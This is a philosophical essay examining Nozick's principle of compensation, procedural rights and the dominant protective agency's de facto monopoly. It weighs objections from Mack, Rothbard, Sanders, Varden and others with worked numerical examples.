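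The duty to compensate restrains the neighbours less than it seems to, because it covers only the driver's disadvantage and ignores the rest of his loss. Suppose he would need $7,000 a year to be as well off, in his own eyes, as he was when he could drive. The neighbours still have to pay only $3,000, so they will impose a ban that is worth $5,000 to them and costs him $7,000. The factory owner's neighbours owe him nothing, so cost would not stop them from forbidding an $80,000 process to gain $500 worth of safety.

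Something else must therefore limit what people may forbid. Nozick says in passing that the principle concerns only activities "whose risk is serious enough to justify prohibition in this manner". But to say how serious the risk must be, he would have to draw the line he could not draw at the start. He can explain whom people must compensate when they may forbid an act, but not which acts they may forbid.

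### "Too short"

A critic may find the idea of forbidding an act and then compensating for the ban confused. If the neighbours have a right to stop the epileptic from driving, they need not pay him when they do so. If they have no such right, offering him money does not give them one, and they should leave him alone.

Nozick answers that this dilemma is "too short" because it leaves out a possibility. The neighbours may have a right to forbid the driving *only provided* they compensate him. If they forbid it without compensating him, they wrong him, even though he has no right to refuse a prohibition that comes with compensation.

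Mack gives an example in his anniversary essay. A huge dead tree stands on your neighbour's land, and there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that a storm will bring it down on your house. That risk may be too small to justify making your neighbour pay to remove the tree, but too large for you to have to put up with. Mack suggests that you may insist on its removal as long as you bear some or all of the cost, for example by paying the tree surgeon.

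Most people would probably agree, so a right to forbid something if you pay is at least coherent. But the example supports a more generous rule than Nozick's. You should help with the bill even if your neighbour could easily afford it, and a comfortable homeowner who pays $900 to remove a tree is hardly worse off than normal. Mack also uses the size of the risk to decide when payment is due. On his view, people must tolerate small risks, may forbid large ones without paying, and may forbid medium ones if they pay. In Nozick's cases, by contrast, the driver and the factory owner may be equally dangerous, but only the driver is compensated, because only he ends up disadvantaged.

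Nozick still has to show that this particular conditional right exists. His reason seems to be the one he gives in the driver's case, that it is unfair to make one person bear the whole burden of everyone's uncertainty. That is a good reason for compensating the driver, but it does less to explain why the neighbours may restrain him.

### Productive exchange

Even if the neighbours are willing to pay, it is unclear why they may set the terms themselves. They know who the driver is and can easily talk to him, so the reasoning that required the film company to ask the orchard owner first implies that they ought to offer the driver money to stay off the road and accept his answer.

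Nozick's reply depends on a distinction between productive and unproductive exchanges. If you sell me apples, I am better off than if you had never dealt with me, but if I pay you not to hurt me, I get only what I would have had if you did not exist. Hiring a bodyguard is therefore productive, while paying a gang for protection from its own violence is not.

That comparison alone would catch too much. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up a hideous building on his own land, as he has every right to do. You would be better off if he did not exist, but Nozick says that paying him to drop the plan is still a productive exchange. It stops being one if he never wanted the building and drew up the plan only so that you would pay him to abandon it. So an exchange is unproductive when two conditions hold:

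- The buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him.
- The seller threatens to act only in order to sell his restraint.

As a test, Nozick asks what would happen if everyone knew that such deals were impossible. The neighbour with the fake plan would have no reason to make it, and you would be no worse off. Nozick sees no reason to share the gains from an unproductive exchange. The buyer need pay no more than what the seller gives up by not acting, and the seller cannot count the payment he hoped to extract as part of his loss.

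The epileptic driver meets only one of the two conditions. If he stays at home, his neighbours are no better off than if he did not exist, but he actually wants to drive. Nozick holds that they owe him compensation only for his disadvantage, since all they get is a smaller chance that he will cross their boundaries.

This cuts the price twice. Suppose, in a larger town, that the ban is worth $10,000 to the neighbours and the driver needs $7,000 to be no worse off. Free bargaining might settle on $9,000. At one point Nozick says that such a person need receive only full compensation, here $7,000, and the idea that the exchange is unproductive explains why the driver should not collect the extra $2,000. Two pages later Nozick says that the person need receive only enough to cover the disadvantage, which might be $3,000. This second cut rests on the judgement that people like the factory owner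 deserve nothing for their lost profits, not on the idea of unproductive exchange.

The man with the ugly building is a harder case. He too meets only one of the conditions, because he really wants to build, yet he may bargain for whatever price he can get, while the driver may not. The difference must be that the man has a right to build and the driver has no similar right to endanger people. But whether the driver has such a right was the question at issue. If he does, the neighbours should have to buy his agreement as they would buy the builder's. Nozick's account of productive exchange therefore can't show by itself that they may proceed without bargaining with him. Nozick must first show that the freedom to take such risks is weaker than the freedom to build on one's own land.

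### Blackmail and acts that "might harm"

Nozick uses the same account to explain what is wrong with blackmail. A blackmailer's silence is valuable to his victim, but the victim would be just as well off if the blackmailer did not exist. By contrast, if leaving out an embarrassing story he has found would cost a writer $5,000 in royalties, Nozick thinks the writer may charge $5,000 to omit it, but not the $50,000 that the person in the story would be willing to pay.

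Nozick quotes Rothbard's view that blackmail "would not be illegal in the free society", because the blackmailer only accepts money for keeping quiet and threatens no violence. If people may either publish true information or keep it to themselves, someone who shares Rothbard's view of rights will find it hard to see why offering a choice between the two should be a crime.

Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, develops this difficulty. Suppose a businessman tells a competitor, "Pay me $1,000 or I will take all your customers." Like any blackmail victim, the competitor would be better off if the businessman dropped dead. Whether the deal also meets Nozick's other condition depends on what the businessman would do if he weren't paid. If he would go after the customers anyway, the competitor gains by being able to buy him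 off. If he is bluffing, the competitor pays for nothing. Wysocki concludes that libertarians should forbid blackmail only when it involves fraud, and that whether an exchange is unproductive does not matter morally in itself.

Mack thinks the wording of the principle of compensation hides the same problem. In the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he calls it "an astonishing fact" that almost nobody has noticed Nozick's use of "might harm" where one would expect "might violate rights". An act can harm people without violating their rights, as when a better restaurant opens next door to theirs. Mack argues that the looser wording lets Nozick say that people may suppress blackmail if they compensate the blackmailer.

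Taken literally, the wording would permit much more. The owner of the old restaurant could forbid the new one because it might ruin him, provided he compensated its owner for any disadvantage. Nozick certainly did not want that, and a small change would prevent it by limiting the principle to acts that might cross a boundary, which is how he describes the driver's case a few pages later. Acts that risk a seizure at the wheel or a bullet to someone's head easily qualify. So does punishing an innocent person, so the change does not undermine the argument about independents. Blackmail fits less easily, and Nozick's reasons for forbidding it remain hard to reconcile with a theory in which people may do anything that violates nobody's rights.

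### Rothbard on risk

Rothbard objected to using force against risk as such. In a passage Warren quotes, he warned that once people may use force against someone for his "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Rothbard thought that if one person's fear of what another might do could justify coercing him, it could justify any tyranny, and Nozick's minimal state would soon become a maximal one.

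Warren rejects a possible reply on Nozick's behalf, that Rothbard and Nozick may disagree only about how much risk people must accept. For example, when a robber points a gun at you, he has not yet shot you and you can't be certain that the gun is loaded, but you are still allowed to act on a probability. Warren answers that an armed robber who enters your house has begun an attack, even if you are unsure how it will end. Known robbers who meet for pizza may make a robbery more likely, but they have not attacked anyone. In Warren's view, force is a proper response to the start of an aggressive act, and probabilities should not decide what counts as one.

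This view handles the robbers well. It also explains why I may stop the roulette player, who has begun something aggressive even if his gun has a great many chambers. It does much worse with a driver who has a seizure every hour and sets off down a crowded street. He is not attacking anybody, and he may hope to hurt no one. If only aggression justifies force, then apparently nobody may take his keys before he loses control of the car, which is hard to believe. If his driving counts as aggressive because an accident is so likely, then the view depends on probability again.

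Rothbard's position looks too strict as a general rule, but he is right to worry about how far Nozick would let people go in forbidding risky acts. Having to pay compensation discourages some bans, but fewer than Nozick suggests, because those who impose a ban pay only for the disadvantage it causes, and often owe nothing. Warren adds that Nozick lets a protective agency act against procedures merely because it does not know how risky they are. An agency that may stop people until they prove themselves safe has much more power than one that must first show they are dangerous.

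### Is it payment for a boundary crossing?

Critics disagree about what the compensation is for. Mack argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the principle applies the weaker view of rights that he finds in chapter 4. On his reading, people whose acts pose a moderate risk have rights against interference, but only a liability rule protects those rights. Others would normally still have to bargain first to find the right price, but that reason for bargaining does not apply when all they gain is protection from harm.

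If Mack is right, Nozick faces an objection the legal scholar Randy Barnett made in 1977 in a passage Warren also quotes. Barnett held that payment after the fact "does not make an aggression permissible". A victim is entitled to compensation because someone has violated his rights, so the compensation can hardly show that no violation occurred.

Nozick rejects Mack's reading. He warns against treating the payment merely as compensation for crossing a border that protects risky acts. Ordinary compensation for a crossing restores the victim to the position he would have been in without it, but the principle of compensation may leave him well short of that. One could redraw the border so that people cross it only when they disadvantage somebody, but Nozick thinks this would distort the situation and that it is clearer to treat the two kinds of compensation separately. He allows that the principle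 might follow from something deeper, but does not try to derive it.

The text supports Nozick's account of his own principle. If the payment were compensation for a boundary crossing, the factory owner should receive his $80,000, but Nozick is sure that he should not. On the better reading, the driver never had a full right to drive despite the danger, only a weaker claim that others not stop him entirely at his own expense. Barnett's objection then fails, because neighbours who forbid him to drive and compensate him have not violated a right that the payment must excuse.

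On both readings, the driver's neighbours can keep him off the road without his agreement, and they wrong him if they do not pay. But the readings differ greatly in scope. If rights in general are claims to payment, anybody may use your orchard or take your car if they pay enough. If only the freedom to endanger others is a mere claim to payment, you can still refuse in all other cases. Nozick needs the narrower reading, which is easy enough to accept in the case of someone who has seizures at the wheel. An independent will object that his case is different, because punishing the man who robbed him is itself one of his rights.

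## Reliable procedures and who judges them

Nozick grants that an independent may punish the man who robbed him. But the independent first has to identify the robber, and if he uses an unreliable method, he might punish an innocent person. Nozick therefore treats using such a method as a risky act, much like driving with epilepsy.

### Why a method of finding guilt is a risk

Suppose an independent identifies thieves by reading tea leaves. Whenever he acts on a reading, he runs a high risk of hurting an innocent person. A method is dangerous in this sense if it is more likely than others to punish innocent people, or to punish guilty people too harshly. A method that lets too many guilty people escape is also unreliable, but Nozick says this gives nobody a reason to forbid it.

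Public fear does not explain why others may stop the tea-leaf reader. If everyone knows that he punishes someone only once every ten years, hardly anyone will fear him, yet Nozick is sure that people may still stop him. The reason must be what he does to the person he is about to punish.

A large number of slightly careless independents is harder to deal with. As with other small risks that add up, nobody in a state of nature, not even an agency, is entitled to choose who may go on punishing. The independents could hold a lottery for a limited number of licences to punish, which the winners might sell. But each would do better to stay out of the scheme and keep punishing while the others held back.

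The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a principle that would bind independents to the rules of a group they had not joined. Nozick, following John Rawls, calls it the principle of fairness. Under this principle, when people restrict their own freedom by the rules of a joint venture that benefits everyone, those who benefit must accept the same restrictions. Nozick argues against it with the example of neighbours who take turns running a public address system, each playing records and telling funny stories for one day a year. After you have listened with some pleasure for 138 days, your turn arrives. Nozick denies that you owe them a day, since you might prefer to have neither the broadcasts nor the work. By the same reasoning, an independent is not bound by a group's rules merely because its members' restraint makes him safer. To justify stopping him, the agency has to show what is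 wrong with his own procedure.

### How many innocent people?

A *procedural right* is a right to have one's guilt and punishment decided by a reliable and fair method. Nozick admits that such rights have "a very unclear status" in a state of nature. A right to whichever known procedure is least likely to find an innocent person guilty would be too demanding, because any procedure becomes safer for the innocent if it punishes fewer people, and the safest would punish no one. Suppose a court convicts 100 people, four of whom are innocent. If it then draws lots and punishes only one in ten of those convicted, it will punish 0.4 innocent people on average instead of four. A second lottery would reduce the average to 0.04.

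So people who want any punishment at all must accept that it will sometimes fall on the innocent. Nozick imagines each person looking for the procedure that minimises the undeserved harm she can expect, whether it comes from courts or from criminals. Let *i* be the chance that a court punishes her for something she did not do, and *c* the chance that she becomes the victim of a crime. If *a* and *b* measure how bad each would be for her, she wants to minimise

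*a* × *i* + *b* × *c*.

Stronger safeguards make *i* smaller, but they also let more guilty people go free, which weakens deterrence and makes *c* larger. She should therefore set the safeguards at the level where making them stronger or weaker would do her more harm than good.

The following invented figures are for a town of 10,000 people choosing among three procedures.

| | Lax | Moderate | Strict |
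|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people punished each year | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Victims of crime each year | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Total harm if both are equally bad | 130 | 120 | 152 |
| Total harm if wrongful punishment is six times as bad | 280 | 170 | 162 |
| Total harm if crime is three times as bad | 330 | 340 | 452 |

Someone who thinks the two harms are equally bad will choose the moderate procedure. Moving from the lax procedure to the moderate one spares 20 innocent people from conviction and adds 10 victims of crime, but moving from the moderate one to the strict one spares 8 and adds 40. Someone who dreads the disgrace of a false conviction will choose the strict procedure, and an old man who lives alone and is terrified of burglars may choose the lax one.

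These people accept the same figures in the first two rows and differ only in how much they mind each harm. Others may think it important that the guilty suffer, apart from any deterrent effect, and may accept a higher risk to themselves to bring that about. Nozick doubts that the law of nature determines how much any of this should count. He also thinks it very implausible that anyone would know the exact error rate of each procedure, so in practice people would disagree about the figures too. He concludes that even "with the best will in the world", people will favour different procedures.

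### The neighbourhood rule

If honest people reasonably prefer different procedures, you cannot forbid someone else's merely because it is slightly more likely than yours to punish the innocent. A third person's procedure is probably slightly safer than yours, so by the same reasoning that person could forbid yours. This holds even if many other people use your procedure. Nozick concludes that people in a state of nature must tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own, though they may apparently forbid far riskier ones.

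Suppose that 2 in every 100 people convicted by the dominant agency are innocent. The agency must tolerate an independent who relies on a panel of neighbours that gets 3 in 100 wrong, but not one who relies on tea leaves and gets 60 wrong. Nozick gives no way of deciding about a panel that gets 8 wrong. The range of error rates people must tolerate also depends on the error rate of their own procedure. People whose procedure gets 5 wrong might have to tolerate both the agency and the panel with 8 errors, even if the agency may forbid that panel.

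The rule doesn't help when each side is convinced that the other's procedure is very dangerous. In *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, Sanders describes such a quarrel from the independent's side. Joe Bock, whose porcelain rocking chair has been stolen, trusts tea leaves completely. The agency down the street uses investigations and long court hearings, which Joe considers a superstition. He has checked some of its verdicts against the leaves and found most of them wrong. He would happily leave the agency alone if there were no danger of it convicting him one day.

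Joe is ridiculous, but he tests the agency's method by his own, just as the agency tests his. They could refer the dispute to a third procedure if they agreed that it was reliable, but Nozick points out that the disagreement may extend "all the way up the ladder of procedures". Sometimes, too, each side would rather fight than lose, and one of them may be right to. Nozick does not think that a state removes this problem, since people may also distrust its courts. His example is the president of Yale, who doubted that members of the Black Panthers, a militant Black organisation, could get a fair trial.

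### The right to be shown

So far the agency has known, or believed, that an independent's procedure is worse than its own, but often it will not know how good the procedure is. Nozick holds that everyone has a right to be shown that a procedure about to be used on him is reliable and fair, or at least no worse than others in use. Anyone who wants to use the procedure must publish the information needed to show this or give it to him, and he may defend himself until they do.

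Once he has the information, he must consider it honestly. If he finds the procedure reliable and fair, he must submit to it, which means only that he may not punish others for using it on him. He may still resist its verdict on the ground that he is innocent, and he need not take part in the trial, though he might be wise to offer a defence.

Nozick denies that anyone may go further and insist on approving every procedure in advance. If individuals had that right, a criminal could refuse to approve any procedure and then punish anyone who tried to punish him. Nothing guarantees that a protective agency would be impartial, even if it seems less likely to abuse the power, and its clients cannot create a new right by joining together. The agency may therefore punish people for using procedures that are unreliable or that nobody has shown to be reliable, but not merely for failing to ask its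 permission.

In practice, an independent might hardly notice the difference. Nozick expects the agency to publish and keep up to date a list of the procedures it accepts, and he says it would take "a brave soul indeed" to use a known procedure that was not on it. The difference still matters morally, because if an independent has a sound procedure and has published enough evidence to show that it is sound, the agency wrongs him by punishing him for using it, even if it is not on the list.

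In his anniversary essay, Mack reads Nozick as allowing the dominant agency to require rival protectors to submit their procedures to regular inspection and to be prepared to give up any that it judges too risky. An honest rival would then become its "dependent affiliate", though Mack acknowledges that Nozick does not explicitly say so. Nozick's text clearly supports a demand for evidence, but a power to veto any procedure the agency judges too risky would be very close to the power of prior approval that Nozick denies to everyone.

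### The guilty client

Suppose an independent judges guilt by reading tea leaves and happens to be right. A client of the agency did steal the independent's horse, and the independent, who has no other evidence, gives the client exactly the punishment he deserves. It is not obvious that this wrongs the client. Nozick asks what the client would be defending himself against if he resisted: "Too high a probability of a punishment he deserves?" If the client has no right to resist, he cannot transfer one to his agency.

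Before an independent punishes one of the agency's clients, the agency does not yet know that the client is guilty. On Nozick's account, it may therefore hold the independent off while it investigates, but must let him go ahead if it finds the client guilty. If his procedure is relatively unreliable, the agency owes him compensation only for any disadvantage the delay causes. If nobody knew how reliable his procedure was and it turns out to be good, the agency owes him full compensation for the delay. It can recover the money from a client who falsely claimed to be innocent, which should discourage clients from lying.

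What the agency may do after the punishment depends partly on what the independent did. If the client was guilty and the independent only took back the value of the horse, Nozick would have the agency take no action, provided people do not fear that kind of act. If the client was innocent, the independent would have to compensate him fully. But Nozick wants the agency to be able to punish someone who uses an unreliable method to inflict a feared punishment, such as a beating, even if the victim was guilty. This would help deter such people from using their methods on the innocent. He recognises that deterrence is not enough to justify punishing them, since some ways of deterring people are impermissible.

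He therefore proposes an *epistemic principle of border crossing*, which concerns what people must know before they act. In the version Nozick relies on, if someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition held, he may not do it until he has made sure, from the best position he could feasibly be in, that the condition holds. Everyone knows that punishing a person violates that person's rights unless he is guilty. Someone who has only read tea leaves has not made sure of anyone's guilt, so he acts wrongly even if the person he punishes is guilty.

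Nozick compares him to a person who takes a bicycle from someone who had stolen it. If anyone may take stolen goods from a thief, the second taker had a right to the bicycle, but he did wrong in taking it because he did not know that. Nozick adds that anyone may punish those who break the principle, but only after making sure that they broke it. The agency could then punish the tea-leaf reader without claiming that a guilty client has procedural rights. Nozick leaves open whether guilty people have such rights and says that his conclusion holds either way.

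Mack objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the argument relies on two meanings of "impermissible". If the word means only "morally wrong", it does not follow that anybody may forcibly stop or punish an impermissible act. If it means "violating someone's rights", force may be justified, but then Nozick has assumed the procedural right that the argument was supposed to do without.

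Nozick is in a poor position to resist this objection. Mocking a grieving neighbour is cruel, but his view of rights does not allow anyone to fine people for it. A few pages earlier, when discussing Hart, he also rejects the idea that people may enforce every obligation that others owe them. So even a duty owed to a particular person is not automatically enforceable. Nozick treats the duty to be careful about evidence here as not owed to the guilty client at all, so he needs a separate argument for enforcing it, which he does not supply.

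Sanders also doubts that ignorance makes the second thief guilty, since that thief was simply stealing. If a man sincerely and correctly believes that his neighbour robbed him, and punishes the neighbour no more than the neighbour deserves, he may not deserve punishment himself, even if his method was poor.

A better argument would rely on the complaints of the innocent clients instead of the guilty one's. Suppose the independent uses tea leaves to decide which of 50 clients to beat. One of them stole the horse, and the other 49 run a serious risk of a beating they do not deserve. Those 49 have the same complaint as someone on whom a stranger has played Russian roulette with a gun that did not fire. Their agency can act for them, whoever the independent picks. This argument relies only on the earlier one about risk and on Nozick's remark that an unreliable enforcer endangers others whether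 or not his procedure goes wrong in a given case. It does not cover an independent who suspects only one person and is right about him.

### The victim who knows

Some independents have better evidence than any court. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, imagines a man whose neighbour rapes him in his own kitchen in broad daylight. The victim sees his attacker clearly, but the attacker leaves no physical evidence. In Locke's state of nature, the victim may punish the attacker. He should check that he was not dreaming and that his mind is working properly, but he need not prove the crime to anyone else.

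If the attacker belongs to a protective agency, however, the victim must convince the agency, which will require more than his word. Varden objects that no client had a right to demand proof on a third party's behalf, so no client could have given that right to an agency. If merely appointing a representative created the right, the attacker could sign a contract, even after the attack, and thereby change what his victim must do. The victim's power to enforce his rights would then depend on somebody else's consent, which is not how Locke understood that power.

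Nozick's principles give the attacker little help. The epistemic principle does not stop the victim from punishing him, because the victim was best placed to know who attacked him. The attacker's right to be shown that a procedure is reliable does little to protect him, since he already knows that the accusation is true. The agency's remaining reason for stopping the victim is that the agency itself does not know whether the accusation is true. That is a good reason to investigate, and most people would want an investigation before an accused person suffers an irreversible punishment. But if the investigation is inconclusive, Nozick has not explained why the victim, who knows the truth, must defer to an agency that does not.

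Varden suggests in a footnote that what Nozick finds plausible may be a duty of accusers rather than a right of criminals. Such a duty would fit the epistemic principle well. It would also sharpen Mack's objection, because others would still need a reason to think they may enforce the duty.

### A monopoly that nobody claims

In Nozick's account, everyone, including independents, has the right to resist procedures that are unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be reliable and fair. The dominant protective agency exercises this right on its clients' behalf. It does not claim to be the only one entitled to resist such procedures, so it does not claim a monopoly.

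Everyone has a right to resist bad procedures, including a right to stop other people from exercising that same right wrongly, but only the dominant agency can exercise it effectively. Nozick calls this a *de facto monopoly* and writes that the agency "alone is in a position to act solely by its own lights." If the agency thinks Joe's tea leaves are unreliable, it can stop him from using them on its clients, but Joe can't stop it from using courts he thinks are unreliable, because the agency is confident in its courts and will punish anyone who resists them.

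The monopoly also helps the agency sell protection, because no competitor can match the promise that "Only those procedures we deem appropriate will be used on our customers." Nozick expects the agency to have a strong tendency to find everyone else's procedures unreliable or unfair, even those identical to its own.

The agency's monopoly covers only the treatment of its clients. Nozick says the agency has no right to interfere if two independents are content to settle a quarrel by reading tea leaves. Sanders concludes that the agency does not even have a de facto monopoly, because independents can resist bad procedures in their conflicts with one another. The agency must also let an independent punish one of its clients if it knows that the independent's procedure is reliable.

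Sanders compares this with Nozick's test for a state earlier in the book. To be a state, an organisation must announce that it will do its best to punish everyone it finds using force without its permission. Sanders argues that the agency threatens to violate independents' rights if it makes that announcement and fails the test if it does not. Nozick sees the problem and relaxes the requirement, which he associates with the sociologist Max Weber, so that a body can count as a state if it is the only effective judge of when force is allowed. He then sometimes calls the agency "a statelike entity" as a reminder of the change.

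Sanders regards this as giving up the original claim. But the dispute over the word "state" should give anarchists little comfort. If nearly everyone is a client, an agency that controls all punishment of its clients already has most of the power anarchists object to. Sanders's more useful criticism is that the agency has no general authority over the territory. Nothing in the argument justifies supervising people who deal only with one another.

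### Does might make right?

Nozick denies that his explanation assumes or claims that "might makes right", though a reader could fairly suspect that the strongest party has simply got its way. He says instead that "might does make enforced prohibitions". The agency's strength determines whose opinion prevails, but not whether that opinion is correct. Like everyone else, the agency has a right to stop procedures that really are defective. It has no right to stop sound procedures that it mistakenly thinks are defective, and doing so wrongs the independent, however strong the agency is.

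Mack defends the monopoly against the objection that an honest rival has just as much right to inspect the dominant agency. He agrees that the rival has this right, but compares the two agencies to people who notice an abandoned $20 bill on the pavement between them. Each is free to pick it up, and when the quicker one does, the slower one has no complaint. Likewise, the rival has no complaint when the dominant agency exercises a right that both have but that the rival is too weak to exercise.

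The comparison makes the agency look better than it should. The slower person never owned the bill and is no worse off than before she saw it. The independent loses the practical use of a right that he did have, and the agency may try him in a court that he honestly distrusts. A closer comparison would be two motorists, each convinced that the other is drunk, where the stronger one takes the other's keys and drives off. He may be right about the other man, but that doesn't show that he is sober himself, and the weaker man had no chance to find out because he couldn't stop him.

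The agency should at least have to show independents that its own courts are reliable, since Nozick gives everyone a right to that information. He says only that the agency will believe its reliability is generally known. If that belief is mistaken, the agency has no right to punish those who resist.

Varden thinks this arrangement replaces right with might. Suppose an independent accuses a client of theft. The client pays the agency to represent him, so it is not a neutral judge, yet it chooses the procedure by which the independent must prove the theft and decides whether he has proved it. The punishment is odd too, because the client agreed to the agency's terms and so comes close to punishing himself. The weaker party lives under the stronger party's preferences rather than the single moral law that Locke thought governs all free people.

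Varden directs this charge at one interpretation of Nozick, on which the agency bans all private punishment of its clients, even by reliable methods. On the other interpretation, the agency bans only unreliable methods, and she argues that compensation then has no role. Nozick's statement that the prohibitions "apply only to those using unreliable or unfair enforcement procedures" supports this narrower interpretation. But the independent's complaint still applies, because the agency decides which procedures are unreliable. He faces the same one-sided arrangement whenever it makes a mistake.

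Nozick's disclaimer is a good answer when there is a fact for the agency to get right. Tea leaves do not identify thieves, however powerful the people who use them. The disclaimer works less well for the choice among the three procedures in the table, where people who agree about every fact still differ because they care about different things, so there may be no correct answer. The neighbourhood rule requires the agency to tolerate reasonable alternatives, but in practice the agency decides where the neighbourhood ends. Unless something other than its own preferences settles that boundary, its right "to act correctly" gives it little guidance.

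Varden draws a more radical conclusion from this uncertainty. If many procedures are reasonable, anyone who enforces one of them on others is imposing a personal choice. She argues that only a public authority can avoid this, because it speaks for everyone and is not a private party to the dispute. People therefore do wrong, in her view, by refusing to leave the state of nature. Her argument would refute the anarchist, but Nozick could hardly accept it, because it denies individuals the natural right to enforce their own rights. Nozick, like Locke and Rothbard, believes in that right, and his agencies get all their powers from it.

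The agency's own decisions are also risky. David Gordon, a senior fellow at the Ludwig von Mises Institute, argues that the dominant agency has no sufficiently low-risk way to rule out other associations' procedures. Punishing someone for using a bad procedure violates his rights unless the procedure really was bad or he failed to show that it was good. Under the epistemic principle, the agency must first make sure that one of these conditions holds, from the best position it can feasibly reach. If it bans a rival's court because of rumours, its own procedure is unreliable, much like the tea-leaf reader's.

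Nozick can therefore reject the claim that might makes right, but only by making his conclusion more conditional than it first appears. The dominant agency respects independents' rights as long as it judges their procedures carefully, tolerates those close to its own and gets the answer right. He has not shown that every prohibition it imposes is permissible. He assumes from the start that people generally do what morality requires. This makes it easier to believe that the agency will behave well, but it does not make its judgement reliable, especially if, as he expects, the agency tends to think badly of everyone else's courts.

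### When the agency is a federation

All this assumes a single agency with opinions of its own. Nozick treats a federation of agencies as "in essence, one", but Childs (1977) and Mack (1978) worried that its members might compete too much to make up a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they could compete over the kinds of protection they offer as well as over prices.

Sanders gives a case that does not fit Nozick's picture of how agencies settle their conflicts. Three agencies have customers scattered evenly across the same area. A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so none is dominant. If they tire of fighting, A might make one agreement with B and a different one with C, and it is hard to see why these agreements should count as a single system of justice.

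Agencies in a peaceful network may agree on how to settle disputes among their own customers without agreeing on how to treat independents. Suppose an independent relies on a panel of twelve neighbours, which agencies A and C accept but B does not. He may then punish A's and C's clients, but B will try to stop him from punishing its own. Unless the others have promised to help, B's success depends on its own strength. No agency can safely act on its judgement alone, and they have no shared judgement to act on together. The network would therefore lack a de facto monopoly even if every household in the territory had bought protection.

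Sanders considers a network of this kind the most likely outcome, and suspects that its members would keep competing for position. But he does not think this weakens Nozick's moral argument much, since the argument requires only that a state could arise. He seems right, because agencies *could* agree on one list of acceptable procedures and promise to enforce it together. They would then act as one body towards independents, even if they still competed for customers. Nozick has to include that agreement in his story, though, because an agreement to settle disputes between agencies does not commit them to a shared list.

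An independent whose procedure is not on the list loses an important deterrent, because a client who thinks of robbing him no longer has to fear his revenge. This is true whether he faces one agency or a united federation.

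## What the independents receive

An independent who can no longer deter clients from robbing him gets no help from the ultraminimal state unless he pays. Nozick accepts that this is a serious disadvantage in daily life, and that the independent's self-help might never have violated anyone's rights. The principle of compensation therefore applies, and the clients whom the ban makes safer must compensate him for the disadvantage.

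Nozick restates the principle here and adds a note that "harm" throughout the book "refers only to border crossings". This answers Mack's worry about the words "might harm".

### Why the payment is protection

The clients could leave independents unprotected and reimburse them after each theft or assault, but Nozick thinks it would be cheaper to protect them. His evidence is that people buy protection for themselves. If it cost less to suffer crimes and cover the losses, people would save their money instead, perhaps pooling it in an insurance scheme. This argument applies to the usual case, and an independent on a remote farm might cost less to reimburse than to guard.

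The agency becomes a minimal state by offering protection to every independent it restrains, but it has to protect them only against its own paying clients. If one independent steals another's horse, the agency owes the victim no help, because its ban never stopped him from going after that thief himself. The agency may charge independents something for the protection it offers, and they may refuse to pay and do without it.

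A refusal does not stop the agency from being a minimal state, because Nozick's earlier test was that everyone in the territory gets a state's protection "or at least, is entitled to get" it. Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, denies that a state has to pass even this test. The United States would still be a state if it stopped protecting one person, and Germany in the late 1930s was a state even though it left many people in its territory unprotected. Roark seems right about how people use the word "state". But Nozick also has a moral reason for the last step, since clients wrong the independents if they impose the ban without compensating them.

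### How much the agency must pay

The clients do not have to provide this protection free, because self-help has costs too. The epileptic driver's neighbours need not pay his whole taxi bill, since he would have spent money on a car, insurance and repairs. If taxis cost $7,000 a year and the car would have cost $4,000, the neighbours owe him $3,000. Roark supposes instead that driving is worth $13,000 a year to a normal person and costs $8,000, so the neighbours owe $5,000. Roark's figure measures what the driver loses by not driving, which is closer to full compensation than to Nozick's narrower standard.

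The driver can put the money he saves on the car towards taxis. An independent who did his own detective work may have spent only his evenings on it, in which case giving it up saves him no money for a premium. Nozick says the agency may not leave such a person to choose between being defenceless and taking paid work to earn the premium. It may count towards the premium only the money he would have spent on self-help and any other money he can spare without disadvantage.

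Let *P* be the price of the agency's cheapest policy, *M* the money that self-help would have cost, and *S* what the independent can spare on top of that without disadvantage. The agency then owes him

subsidy = max(0, *P* − *M* − *S*).

The "max" means that the subsidy never falls below zero. Suppose the cheapest policy costs $600 a year.

| Independent | Self-help would have cost (*M*) | Can also spare (*S*) | Subsidy | Pays for the policy |
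|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labourer | $50 | $0 | $550 | $50 |
| Carpenter | $150 | $200 | $250 | $350 |
| Landowner | $100 | $5,000 | $0 | $600 |

The labourer used to watch his own hut at night and spent $50, mostly on locks and lamp oil. For the same $50 he now gets professional protection against clients and has his nights free, so he may even be better off. The carpenter has some savings and pays more than half the price. The landowner can easily afford the policy, so the agency owes him nothing, although it costs him $500 a year more than protecting himself did. Full compensation would have to cover whatever part of that loss left him worse off by his own judgment.

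The agency can give the carpenter $250 towards the policy or charge him $350 for it. In a note, Nozick asks whether the agency may also charge people for the time and energy they save, but he doesn't answer. Charging the labourer for his free nights would force him to find paid work, which Nozick has just ruled out.

The three independents in the table receive different amounts, so Rothbard is wrong to complain, in his Mises Daily chapter, that Nozick has the state compensate everyone uniformly. But he is right that the compensation ignores their different preferences, because the amounts depend on what each independent can afford and not on how much he minds the ban.

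*S* is the hardest number to settle. Nozick has no theory of disadvantage, so he can't say why the carpenter can spare $200 rather than $100 or $300. The agency would presumably set *S*, and it would have to pay a dollar less for every dollar it added.

### Is this redistribution?

Clients pay more than their own protection costs, and the difference goes to poor independents. Nozick denies that this is redistribution, which he attacks in Part II, though it looks like it. He argues that whether an arrangement is redistributive depends on the reasons for it, not on whether it moves money from some people to others. Nobody would call it redistribution when a court makes a thief return $500. The clients likewise owe the independents compensation for the disadvantages the ban imposes on them.

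Nozick imagines the agency selling two policies. One covers ordinary theft and assault, and the other also protects the holder against risky private punishment. Suppose 900 clients buy the wider policy and 100 buy the narrower one, while 20 independents need subsidies averaging $450. The subsidies total $9,000, so each of the 900 pays $10. The other 100 pay nothing towards them, and independents may still punish them by their own methods. So only the clients who benefit from the ban pay for the subsidies. Nozick expects nearly everyone to choose the wider policy, despite its extra cost.

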